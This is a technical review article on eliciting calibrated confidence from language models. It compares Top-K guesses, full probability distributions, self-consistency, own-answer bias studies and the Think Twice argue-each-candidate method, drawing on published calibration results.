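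For every model Wu and colleagues tested, Top-3 was the best of the four prompts they tried, and it needs only one response. Assigning the probabilities in a separate second step made the result worse each time, as it had in most cases for gpt-3.5-turbo in 2023.

The benchmark also gives clearer evidence about ranking. Wu and colleagues report the AURC, which averages the error rate of the accepted answers, whereas Tian and colleagues' AUC averages their accuracy. Both the AURC and the overall accuracy stayed about the same across prompts, so the ranking can't have changed much. The improvement came from lower confidence scores for wrong answers.

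All the Top-3 scores are still negative, so a user with no fixed threshold would do better to decline every answer than to rely on these numbers. The prompt causes a little of this because the three probabilities must total 1. The highest therefore can't be below 0.33, while the five models answered between 9% and 20% of the questions correctly when asked for one answer. But a model that was right 9% of the time and always stated 0.33 would score about −0.04, so most of GPT-4o-mini's −0.42 comes from confidence well above that minimum.

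The last column shows the results of correcting stated confidence with labeled data. Wu and colleagues took the single stated numbers and fitted a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy on 1,000 questions with known answers. Like temperature scaling, this correction never reverses the order of two answers. It beat Top-3 for all five models, and for GPT-oss-120B, 50 labeled questions worked nearly as well as 1,000. Top-K is therefore most useful when labeled questions are unavailable or differ too much from the ones users will ask.

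### Distributing probability over all the answers

The benchmark's prompt both requires alternatives and fixes the total of their probabilities, so it can't show which of the two reduces overconfidence. Wang and colleagues tested them separately. In their method, the verbalized probability distribution, the model reasons step by step, lists every plausible answer, and assigns probabilities that must total 1. For open-ended questions, the list always includes "None of the above", so the model can assign probability to answers it hasn't listed.

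The table gives averages over three multiple-choice tests, two of them medical, for GPT-4.1 and for Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1: AUROC | ECE | Qwen3-4B: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, one number | 0.648 | 0.263 | 0.658 | 0.425 |
| Top-2, no required total | 0.734 | 0.178 | 0.655 | 0.393 |
| All answers, no required total | 0.680 | 0.223 | 0.629 | 0.391 |
| All answers, total must be 1 | 0.760 | 0.136 | 0.670 | 0.202 |
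| All answers, divided by their total afterwards | 0.750 | 0.109 | 0.645 | 0.145 |

When the probabilities didn't have to add up to a set total, GPT-4.1 was no better calibrated when it covered all the answers than when it gave two guesses. Requiring the total lowered its ECE from 0.223 to 0.136 and nearly halved Qwen's. The number of guesses mattered much less. On MMLU-Pro, one of the three tests, Qwen's ECE was 0.230 with two guesses, 0.233 with four, and 0.216 with as many guesses as there were options.

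Dividing the scores by their total afterwards gave an even lower ECE, but it can worsen the ranking of answers by confidence. Suppose a model gives its two guesses 0.9 and 0.6 on one question, and 0.8 and 0.1 on another. Division changes the top scores to 0.60 and 0.89, reversing their order. The reversal helps only if the second guess's score is informative, and that score comes from the same model and may be biased too. On open-ended questions, GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.718 when the model had to make its scores total 1, and 0.674 when Wang and colleagues divided them afterwards.

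Including "None of the above" also helps on open-ended questions. When Wang and colleagues removed it from the prompt, Qwen's ECE rose from 0.331 to 0.501 and its AUROC fell from 0.681 to 0.597. GPT-4.1 can name the right answer more often, and its ECE rose only from 0.100 to 0.126.

The results for GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, were similar but the differences were smaller. Its average ECE over five tests was 0.154 with one number, 0.143 with Top-2 and 0.104 with a full distribution. Its AUROC was 0.760, 0.768 and 0.778 respectively. Most of the improvement in ECE came from the hardest test, MedXpertQA, where the model was right less than half of the time. On MedQA, where it got about 94% right, ECE rose from 0.042 with one number to 0.086 with Top-2 and 0.081 with the distribution. As with GPT-4 on TriviaQA in 2023, asking for alternatives seems to hurt calibration when the single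 number was already accurate.

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) ran a related experiment on models that included some from late 2026. The models read a short description of a scene and estimated how probable a statement about it was, before and after receiving new information. They gave either one probability or five possible values with weights that had to total 1. In all 15 configurations, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the five-value format produced fewer probabilities near 0% or 100%. In most of them, the weighted average also moved less in response to the new information. This is only indirect evidence about Top-K, because the five values were estimates of one probability, while Top-K asks for different answers to a question. Still, it suggests that a format that makes probabilities less extreme can also make them less sensitive to evidence.

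Mathematics is a clear exception to the benefits of listing alternatives. On OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems, Wang and colleagues got these results with Qwen3-4B:

| Prompt | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, one number | 0.734 | 0.741 | 0.239 |
| Top-2 | 0.684 | 0.774 | 0.281 |
| Full distribution | 0.670 | 0.653 | 0.305 |

Both list prompts made the model solve fewer problems and worsened its calibration, and the distribution prompt also worsened the ranking. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model having no natural second candidate, since a chain of calculations normally leads to one result, whereas a factual question can have several plausible names as answers. Larger models' stated confidence is also poorly calibrated in mathematics. *Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports average ECEs between 0.321 and 0.402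 for DeepSeek-V3.2's verbalized scores on mathematical benchmarks.

Training can repair much of the damage. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on other math problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that value and the stated confidence. In the distribution format, a response whose probabilities didn't total 1 got a reward of −1. After training, the model solved between 73% and 74% of the OlympiadBench problems with each of the three prompts. The ECE was 0.201 with Top-2 and 0.205 with the distribution, slightly better than the 0.229 for a single number. People who can only prompt a finished model can't do this, so for math problems they would do better to ask for one answer and one number.

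## Why can the confidence given to other answers mislead?

Both self-consistency and Top-K score the target answer against alternatives. In self-consistency, every sample that gives a different answer lowers the target's share, and in Top-K, the probability assigned to another guess should leave less for the target. A wrong target often keeps a high score despite the alternatives, and one explanation is that the same model produces the wrong answer, the alternatives and their scores.

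Li and colleagues made this argument in the first version of their paper, in March 2024. They said that self-consistency, Top-K and hybrid scores (which combine agreement among samples with the model's own assessment of its answers) all involve other answers, but do little to correct overconfidence because the same bias affects those answers' scores. The later version of the paper instead criticizes existing methods for evaluating only answers the model generated.

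Adding the right answer could help if it is missing from the list of candidates, but if the scores themselves are biased, a longer list scored the same way will have the same bias.

### A bias that the total doesn't reveal

The 2024 argument has three steps:

1. A model favors its own answer.
2. The same model proposes the alternatives and scores them.
3. The alternatives therefore get too little weight, and the confidence in the target stays too high.

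This would be hard to notice. Suppose that without any bias, a model would give three candidate answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and a bias triples the weight of the target answer.

| Candidate | Probability without bias | Weight with bias | Probability with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.667 |
| Second answer | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.194 |
| Third answer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.139 |
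| Total | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 |

The biased probabilities add up to 1, so dividing them by their total changes nothing. The second answer is still 1.4 times as likely as the third. Someone who sees only the last column can't tell that 0.667 should have been 0.40.

More sampling doesn't help either, because it only brings the self-consistency confidence closer to 0.667.

Tripling the target's weight triples its odds, which are its probability divided by the probability of everything else. Odds of 0.40 to 0.60 become 1.20 to 0.60, or two to one, so the target's probability rises from 0.40 to about 0.667. That gain of 0.267 is close to the most that tripling can add. The size of the distortion depends on the target's starting probability, and a target at 0.90 would rise only to 0.964.

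The bias harms ranking when its strength varies between questions. For example, a target with an unbiased probability of 0.60 and no bias still scores 0.60, but a target at 0.40 whose weight is tripled scores 0.667 and ranks above it. If the bias were equally strong on every question, scores would be miscalibrated, but a target with a higher unbiased probability would still get a higher score. A correction fitted to questions with known answers could then undo the bias.

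The example also shows that the target's score stays too high only if the model favors the target over its other guesses, an assumption missing from the argument's first step. If the bias tripled the weight of all three answers, dividing by the total would restore 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 exactly. In a Top-K list, a general tendency to trust whatever the model wrote would cancel out in the same way, because the model wrote every guess.

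### Do models favor their own answers?

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that showed or hid a model's earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with two options, such as which of two latitudes belongs to a certain city. A second prompt asked for a final answer and either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It could also include advice that the researchers had made up and attributed to another model. They measured confidence from the token probabilities of the two options, so the results don't cover verbalized confidence.

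Showing a model its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 for Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, 0.20 for Gemma 3 27B, and 0.14 for GPT-4o. Token probabilities weren't available for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, but it changed its answer 42.6% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from research on people, who tend to think better of an option after choosing it. It is a form of own-answer bias, a model's tendency to trust an answer because it generated it.

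When the second prompt contained no advice, the model had no new information, so its confidence should not have changed. Gemma 3 12B's confidence in the first answer stayed the same on average when that answer was hidden, but rose by 0.21 when it was visible. GPT-4o's confidence rose by 0.14 when the answer was visible and fell by 0.15 when it was hidden, an error of about the same size in the opposite direction.

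The researchers tested three other explanations:

- **Copying.** The model might repeat the visible answer without looking at the question again. To check, they asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the display showed its real answer.
- **Information in the prompt.** The model might rely more on what the prompt contains than on what it learned in training. The researchers therefore invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the model needed no knowledge of its own. The bias was about as strong as before: the model changed its answer 17.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.
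- **Any visible answer.** A displayed answer might attract the model whoever gave it. But when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model, the rate of change was 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, and the bias disappeared. That prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may explain part of the difference.

This is the closest real case to the tripled weight. With only two options, the other option loses whatever the chosen one gains. If GPT-4o started at 0.78, a rise of 0.14 would multiply the odds of its answer by about 3.2.

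Models can, however, give too much weight to an alternative that comes from someone else. In the same experiment, advice that contradicted a hidden first answer moved Gemma 3 12B's confidence 2.6 times as far as the adviser's stated accuracy justified. GPT-4o switched answers 83.8% of the time when the advice contradicted it, even when its own answer was displayed. In self-consistency and Top-K, by contrast, the alternatives come from the model itself.

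### What happens when each option gets its own prompt?

Kumaran and colleagues studied confidence in one chosen answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked models for their confidence in every option, using an independent prompt for each, a method called separate elicitation. They tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions. The option appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message with the question.

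The models gave their confidence in three ways: as P(True), as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers. On average, confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for phrases. The gap varied greatly between models. For percentages, it was 1.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 35.4 for the larger Qwen3. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, had gaps of 7.6 points for P(True), 11.2 for percentages and 22.2 for phrases.

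The researchers attributed each of the four options to the model in turn, so at least three of the "own" answers to each question were ones it wouldn't have chosen. They also changed the wording from "the answer" to "your answer". The experiment therefore measures the effect of telling a model that an answer is its own. On GSM8K math problems, however, the models generated the answers themselves, and the gap was still between 10.1 and 19.5 points.

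The bias also varied between answers. Some wrong options had a confidence close to zero when the user supplied them and as much as 60% when they appeared as the model's own. A rise from 5% to 60% would multiply the odds by more than 28. A bias that varies this much can rank wrong answers above right ones, which a bias of constant strength could not do.

Exactly one option is right, so the confidence in the four options should total 100%. With P(True), the average total was about 135% when the user supplied the answers and 198% when they appeared as the model's own. With stated percentages, the totals were about 243% and 315%. Attributing the answers to the user removed 63 of the 98 points above 100% for P(True), but only 72 of the 215 for stated percentages, so most of the excess in stated percentages must have another cause. That cause may be suggestibility, a model's tendency to give a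 claim more credence because the prompt presents it. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) proposes suggestibility as a source of overconfidence.

These totals contradict the third step of the argument, at least when each candidate answer gets its own prompt. The scores for the alternatives are then too high. They can be too low when the candidates share a fixed total, as in self-consistency and in Top-K prompts that require the probabilities to add up to 1. With separate prompts, a total far above 100% at least shows that something is wrong with the scores.

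### What does a stated probability measure?

Confidence scores also may not mainly reflect how likely an answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Later, the models saw the answer again and, without prior warning, had to choose between giving it to a user and replacing it with "I don't know".

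In four models answering without extended reasoning, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68. It was better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer, with an AUROC higher by a median of 0.13 when the models rated their confidence in words and 0.20 when they used numbers. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, and predicted whether the model would stand by its answer about as well as they predicted correctness. Stated confidence showed the same pattern in four reasoning models.

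Part of this could happen even if stated confidence is a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. If a model keeps every answer whose confidence exceeds some threshold, its confidence will predict that choice very well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted the model's choice, but it predicted correctness at close to chance.

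In the experiment, the model was asked for its confidence in only one answer. If the result also holds for Top-K lists, the number next to the first guess partly measures the model's tendency to commit to that guess. A low number next to the second guess would then be only weak evidence that the second guess is wrong.

### Does one bias govern both proposing and scoring?

The second step of the argument is true by construction. In Top-K, the model gives its guesses and their probabilities in a single response. Self-consistency has no separate scoring step, because an answer's score is how often it appears. But this doesn't imply that a model asked to judge answers will always prefer the one it is most likely to generate.

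Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared the two using Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions. For each question, they collected ten candidate answers with beam search, which looks for the most likely sequences of tokens instead of sampling at random. They then asked the model about each candidate in a separate prompt and computed P(True). The answer the model was most likely to generate also had the highest P(True) on only 592 questions.

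Generating and judging therefore don't share all their errors, so one could correct some of the other's. The count doesn't show which was right when they disagreed. Some disagreements may also mean little, because this model's P(True) values cluster near 1, so a tiny difference can decide which candidate ranks first.

The judgments in this test were also more independent than those in a Top-K list. Each prompt contained one candidate and no earlier commitment by the model, whereas in a one-stage Top-K list the model has already committed to a first guess. In self-consistency, the model generates each sample without access to its previous answers, so the bias that Kumaran and colleagues measured can't carry over from one sample to the next. If self-consistency confidence is too high, the cause must be in how the model generates answers, such as a misconception that it repeats in nearly every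 sample.

### Other reasons why an alternative gets too little weight

Own-answer bias is one route to an inflated target. Two others can produce the same result, and they call for different remedies.

In the first, the model assigns a confidence score to its first guess and then chooses the other scores to fit it. Li and colleagues give two examples from PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question. One question asks how to repair a torn shirt, and the right option adds that the shirt should be turned inside out before sewing. The other asks whether to use a dry or damp sponge to get fur off a couch. GPT-3.5 chose the wrong option both times, giving it 0.7 and the other option 0.3.

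If there are only two options and the probabilities total 1, the second number follows from the first and adds no information. In the examples, the model may have arrived at 0.3 by subtraction, but a careful forecaster who gave one option 0.7 would also give the other 0.3. Asking about the second option in a separate prompt would help distinguish subtraction from careful forecasting. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that options that share 100% in a list can total 200% or 300% when the model considers them one at a time, which suggests that the second number would often change.

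However, models don't always make their confidence scores add up to 1. Jhang notes that when Wang and Stengel-Eskin had a model list several candidates with a confidence for each, the scores often totaled more than 1, and the model was still overconfident. Where that happens, the confidence given to the first guess hasn't lowered the confidence given to the others, and all the scores are too high.

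Confidence in the target can also be too high because the list is missing an answer. Suppose that the correct answer deserves a probability of 0.30 and three wrong answers, starting with the target, deserve 0.28, 0.245 and 0.175. If the list omits the correct answer and the rest must total 1, the wrong answers rise to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The target's probability rises even though the model hasn't favored it over the other listed answers. The new probabilities are the "unbiased" figures from the earlier example, so tripling the target's weight would then raise its probability to 0.667.

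Self-consistency can miss the correct answer too. If a model generates that answer 2% of the time, a set of ten samples will not include it in 82% of cases. A larger set will eventually include it, but it will still make up only about 2% of the samples.

The "None of the above" option that Wang and colleagues used addresses this problem. Removing it worsened both calibration and ranking, and GPT-4.1's AUROC, which measures ranking, fell from 0.718 to 0.688 on open-ended questions.

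A missing answer can't be the whole explanation. In Li and colleagues' own comparison, K equaled the number of options, so the Top-K list had room for every possible answer. Yet GPT-3.5's scores did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.636 on SNLI and 0.533 on HANS, two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. This result fits the criticism in the paper's first version better than the one in its later version.

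### The experiment with counterfactual pairs

Li and colleagues supported their case with a preliminary experiment on a dataset in which people had made small edits to texts so that their correct labels changed. For example, replacing a few words might turn a favorable film review into an unfavorable one. The dataset covers the sentiment of film reviews, which has two labels, and the relation between two sentences, which has three. For each task, the researchers drew 300 pairs of original and edited texts and gave both versions to GPT-3.5 with the Top-K prompt.

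The two texts in a pair have different correct labels. If the model gives both the same label, at least one of its answers must be wrong. The researchers used this to adjust the confidence in the answer to the original text. Let c₁ be that confidence, c₂ the confidence in the answer to the edited text, and k the number of labels:

- If the two answers differ, the new confidence is (c₁ + c₂)/2.
- If the two answers are the same, it is (c₁ + (1 − c₂)/(k − 1))/2.

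The term (1 − c₂)/(k − 1) splits the confidence not given to the second answer evenly among the other labels. Suppose the model calls a review positive with a confidence of 0.9. If it calls the edited review negative with a confidence of 0.8, the new confidence is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. If it calls the edited review positive with the same confidence, the new confidence is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55.

The adjustment gave a higher AUROC than either self-consistency or plain Top-K, mainly by lowering the scores of wrong answers. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that considering other answers can reduce misplaced trust.

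The support is indirect, because the adjustment relies on a guarantee from human editors, not the model, that the two labels differ. That guarantee alone is very informative. If a model labels 85% of reviews correctly and makes its errors on the two members of a pair independently, its first answer is right 97% of the time when its two answers differ, but only 50% of the time when they match. Checking whether the answers differ would then give an AUROC of 0.85 without any confidence scores.

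The experiment therefore shows that an outside consistency check can expose wrong answers, but not that biased scores for the alternatives caused Top-K's overconfidence. A user with a new question also has no edited version of it whose answer is guaranteed to differ, so Li and colleagues turned to a method in which the model argues for each candidate answer before scoring it.

### But Top-K did lower the calibration error

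Asking for several guesses sharply reduced the calibration error of 2023's chatbots on most of the questions that Tian and colleagues tried. This seems to conflict with the claim that biased alternatives do little to correct overconfidence.

Asking for alternatives could reduce the bias without removing it, though. If it reduced the extra weight on the target from triple to double, the target's probability in the earlier example would fall from 0.667 to 0.571. The error would drop by more than a third, but the score would still be far above the unbiased value of 0.40. If the reduction were the same on every question, the ranking of answers wouldn't improve.

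Newer models mostly show the same pattern. The table gives further results from Wang and colleagues, who compared a prompt asking for a single confidence score with a Top-2 prompt.

| Model and type of question | ECE, one number | ECE, Top-2 | AUROC, one number | AUROC, Top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, open-ended | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.645 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-30B, multiple choice | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.656 | 0.645 |
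| Qwen3-30B, open-ended | 0.519 | 0.477 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| DeepSeek-V3, multiple choice | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.689 | 0.707 |
| DeepSeek-V3, open-ended | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.712 | 0.671 |
| GPT-4.1, open-ended | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.679 | 0.705 |

The calibration error fell in every row but remained large, and for the Qwen models the drop was very small relative to the error. The AUROC rose in three rows and fell in three. Asking these models for a second guess did more to lower their confidence scores than to distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

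GPT-4.1 is the exception. Its AUROC rose on both open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and the multiple-choice gain, from 0.648 to 0.734, is too large to attribute to a general lowering of the scores. The claim that Top-K does little to correct overconfidence is too strong for this model.

Training can produce a similar gain in a much smaller model. After Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B's AUROC on multiple-choice questions was 0.624 with one number and 0.699 with two guesses. Two other small models did not benefit from the second guess on those questions. Llama-3.2-3B had an AUROC of 0.600 with one number and 0.579 with two guesses, and Qwen3-8B had 0.672 with one number and 0.667 with two guesses.

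## Does it help to have the model argue for every candidate first?

In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed Think Twice, a method in which the model argues for every candidate answer before giving any of them a probability. If some alternatives score too low because the model never considered them properly, arguing for them first should raise their scores.

### The method step by step

1. The model answers the question. Its answer is the target.
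2. For each candidate, a separate prompt states that this candidate is the answer and asks for an explanation that justifies it.
3. A Top-K prompt lists all the explanations as "possible explanations" and asks for the probability of every candidate.
4. The same prompt runs again with the explanations in reverse order. The confidence in the target is the average of its two probabilities.

With N candidates, scoring an answer takes N + 2 requests. In the torn shirt example, plain Top-K gave the wrong option a probability of 0.7. This fell to 0.6 when the explanation for that option came first, and to 0.3 when the other explanation came first. The average is 0.45, so the model no longer favors the wrong answer.

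*Think Twice Before Assure* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper, explains why the prompt gives the model an answer to justify. When a model reasons from a question toward an answer, its bias can steer it to the answer it already favors. If the prompt supplies the answer, the model only has to find reasons that connect that answer to the question, and every candidate gets the same treatment. The scoring prompt also doesn't attribute the explanations to the model, which should weaken the extra confidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured when an answer appeared as the model's own. But the same model still weighs the explanations, so a bias can return at that step.

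### Results from 2024

Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 300 questions from each of six datasets. IMDB and Flipkart involve judging whether a film or product review is favorable, SNLI and HANS involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, and CommonsenseQA and PIQA test everyday knowledge. All methods scored the same target answers. The table gives the AUROC.

| Method | Requests | IMDB | Flipkart | SNLI | HANS | CommonsenseQA | PIQA |
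|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 30 | 0.655 | 0.714 | 0.633 | 0.560 | 0.707 | 0.786 |
| Self-consistency with reasoning | 30 | 0.756 | 0.728 | 0.667 | 0.594 | 0.818 | 0.767 |
| Top-K | 1 | 0.828 | 0.793 | 0.636 | 0.533 | 0.694 | 0.768 |
| Hybrid of agreement and Top-K | 31 | 0.870 | 0.795 | 0.667 | 0.620 | 0.775 | 0.824 |
| Average of five Top-K prompts | 5 | 0.877 | 0.764 | 0.690 | 0.719 | 0.787 | 0.879 |
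| Think Twice | 4 to 7 | 0.879 | 0.813 | 0.779 | 0.699 | 0.835 | 0.834 |

Think Twice had the highest AUROC on four of the six datasets and needed far fewer requests than self-consistency. However, its lead of 0.009 over the hybrid on IMDB is not meaningful, because a change in the rank of a single wrong answer could produce it. GPT-3.5 classified 95% of those reviews correctly, which leaves about 15 wrong answers, and each accounts for 0.067 of the AUROC. The result on SNLI is much stronger, because the model got 38% of those questions wrong and the lead over the hybrid was 0.112.

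The method in the fifth row is the most demanding comparison for Think Twice. It averages the results of five Top-K prompts with different layouts and option orders, without explanations. It takes about as much compute as Think Twice and beat it on HANS and PIQA.

### Do the arguments cause the improvement?

Li and colleagues also changed one step of the method at a time. Plain Top-K is repeated in the last row for comparison.

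| Version | IMDB | Flipkart | SNLI | HANS | CommonsenseQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.879 | 0.813 | 0.779 | 0.699 | 0.839 | 0.834 |
| Ordinary reasoning instead of justifications | 0.724 | 0.766 | 0.671 | 0.537 | 0.787 | 0.813 |
| One justification per scoring prompt | 0.865 | 0.795 | 0.685 | 0.541 | 0.833 | 0.840 |
| One fixed order | 0.759 | 0.717 | 0.706 | 0.607 | 0.803 | 0.804 |
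| Plain Top-K | 0.828 | 0.793 | 0.636 | 0.533 | 0.694 | 0.768 |

In the second row, the model wrote the same number of explanations but was given only the question, so several could argue for the same answer. The AUROC fell on every dataset. On HANS it was almost the same as with no explanations, and on IMDB it was much lower. For the method to help, the explanations therefore have to cover the other candidates, as Li and colleagues' account predicts. Extra reasoning text can't account for the gains.

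For the third row, the researchers put a single justification in each scoring prompt and averaged the resulting scores. This made little difference except on SNLI and HANS, where it removed most or nearly all of the gain over plain Top-K. Li and colleagues suggest that the options in everyday-knowledge questions are more independent of each other than SNLI's labels, which are "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". It is hard to judge whether "neutral" fits without considering the case for the other two.

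Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Beyond Bias*, found independent support for arguing from a given answer. They tested the open model Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU's four-option exam questions. When the model reasoned freely, it chose option C nearly every time and never chose D, although the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. When it reasoned about each option in a separate prompt, its choices were spread almost as evenly as the right answers. Accuracy was 38.0% without reasoning, 35.6% with free reasoning and 42.8% when the model evaluated each option separately. Moore and colleagues compare the effect of free reasoning to confirmation bias, in which a first preference shapes the reasoning that follows. They tested only one small model, limited its reasoning to 100 tokens, and measured only which answers it chose, so it is unclear whether its confidence scores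 improved too.

### The order of the arguments

The fixed-order results are the least favorable to the method. On both sets of reviews, a single fixed-order pass with arguments ranked answers worse, as measured by AUROC, than plain Top-K, which uses no arguments.

Li and colleagues' examples suggest why. In the shirt example, the model preferred whichever option had its explanation first. In the question about getting fur off a couch, whichever option was argued first got 0.7 and the other got 0.3, so the target averaged 0.5 across the two orders. A model that ignored the content of the arguments and always gave the first one 0.7 would get the same average, so the 0.5 may not reflect real doubt about the answer.

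Reversing the order is still useful because it tests how stable the model's confidence in an answer is. After averaging, a target that scores high in both orders keeps its high score, while one whose score depends on the order drops toward the middle. Some of the method's advantage probably comes from this test and would appear without any arguments. Averaging plain Top-K over two orders of the options would show how much, but the closest comparison in the study is the five-prompt average, which also varies the wording.

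Presenting the explanations in two orders, one the reverse of the other, balances the positions of two candidates. With three or more, some imbalance remains because the middle explanation stays in the middle. In the SNLI test, the explanation for "neutral" was always second.

Newer models are also sensitive to order. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to tell an original piece of machine learning research from a version with a planted flaw. Swapping the two often changed a model's reported confidence and the length of its reasoning, even when it chose correctly both times. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) gave models the facts of court cases with arguments for both sides. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of trials. The researchers chose 15 cases on which the judges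 had disagreed. Order probably matters less when one answer is clearly better, but confidence scores are most needed on close questions like these.

### Where the method helped little

The gains were smaller or absent with other models. On Flipkart, the AUROC for GPT-4 was 0.810 with Think Twice and 0.808 with Top-K. With Zhipu AI's GLM-4, Think Twice reached 0.833 on Flipkart, compared with 0.811 for Top-K, but on CommonsenseQA it reached only 0.725, compared with 0.831 for agreement among reasoned answers.

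Google's Gemini often generated its own answer and justified that instead of the assigned one, which defeats the purpose of the method. Think Twice was not the best method on any of the three datasets Li and colleagues tried with Gemini. On PIQA, its AUROC was 0.826, compared with 0.858 for agreement among reasoned answers and 0.865 for the five-prompt average.

The wording of the prompt matters too. With three ChatGPT rewordings of the justification prompt, AUROC averaged 0.627 on HANS and 0.780 on Flipkart, down from 0.699 and 0.813 in the main test. The Flipkart average is slightly below that of plain Top-K.

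The ranking improved, but many wrong answers still had high scores. On SNLI, where the ranking improved most, the ECE was still 0.157. On HANS, accepting only answers that scored above 0.5 raised accuracy from 62% to just 69%.

The method also needs a list of candidates, which open-ended questions don't provide. For TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues used two answers, one from GPT-3.5 and one from GLM-4. The AUROC was 0.623, barely above Top-K's 0.618, and the ECE was 0.060, compared with Top-K's 0.056. Such a short list may have lacked the right answer, leaving the model to compare arguments for two wrong ones. A longer list is more likely to include the right answer, but each added candidate requires another request and lengthens the scoring prompt.

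### Can a good argument for a wrong answer do harm?

Language models can argue fluently for almost anything, so arguing for a wrong answer may raise that answer's score. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) measured how easily such arguments sway a model. They had each model write arguments for the wrong options of MMLU questions. In a new session, the model answered the question. If it was right, they showed it one of its own arguments and asked again.

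The seven models dropped their correct answers between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time. For GPT-5.1, the rate was 23.4%, and a one-sentence argument worked about as well as a ten-sentence one. When the prompt said that the model had written the argument itself in an earlier session, GPT-5.1's rate rose to 30.4%, and the average across all seven models rose by 7.1 percentage points. This is a reason to keep presenting the explanations in Think Twice without naming an author.

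These rates probably overstate the danger for Think Twice, because it also includes an argument for the right answer if that answer is on the list, and because the models were tested with reasoning switched off. Still, the result shows that an argument for a wrong answer can mislead a model even when it could have answered correctly, and Think Twice depends on the model favoring the better argument.

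Wording alone can also affect confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) identified phrases in models' reasoning that raise their confidence, then suppressed those phrases. Calibration improved in most models, with little change in accuracy. For one Qwen3 model, a variant of the ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.166. If one candidate's justification contains more of these phrases, its score may rise even though the candidate is no more likely to be correct.

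One possible safeguard is to weight the explanations. Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, found with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that an explanation's probability as text doesn't always match the correctness of the answer it supports. They therefore sampled explanations and asked the model to rate how logically each one followed from the question. The confidence in an answer is its average probability given each explanation, weighted by these ratings. On average over five datasets, this ranked answers better than agreement or Top-K. However, the method requires token probabilities, and the model that writes the explanations also rates their logic.

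Asking a model to consider the other side can also reduce its overconfidence without eliminating it. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), the debaters' average confidence that they would win rose by 10 to 11 percentage points over a debate. When the prompt asked them to consider why the opponent could win, it rose by only 3 points, from 67% to 70%. The average should have been 50%, since only one side can win.

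### Scoring every label in one response

Calibrated Reflection, a method from Amazon, uses a single response instead of separate requests. Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs*, designed it for ratings, such as the quality of a chatbot's reply on a five-point scale. The model assesses each possible label, looks for errors in its assessment, revises it, and then states the probability that the label is correct. Unlike in Think Twice, the model can argue against a label as well as for it.

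A formula then adjusts the confidence in the highest-scoring label. It multiplies each label's score by 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance from the chosen label, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the original scores. The adjusted confidence is therefore higher when the other scores belong to labels near the chosen one. Suppose the model assigns 0.9 to a rating of 4 and 0.6 to a rating of 5, with no other scores. The adjusted confidence is (0.9 + 0.3)/1.5 = 0.80. If the 0.6 went to a rating of 1 instead, it would be (0.9 + 0.15)/1.5 = 0.70.

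Bodhwani and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral-7B, both now old. These are their results on Amazon's own collection of 314 conversations, which people had rated on eight qualities:

| Prompt | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number, with reflection | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.687 |
| All labels | 0.169 | 0.138 | 0.591 |
| All labels, with reflection | 0.301 | 0.256 | 0.697 |
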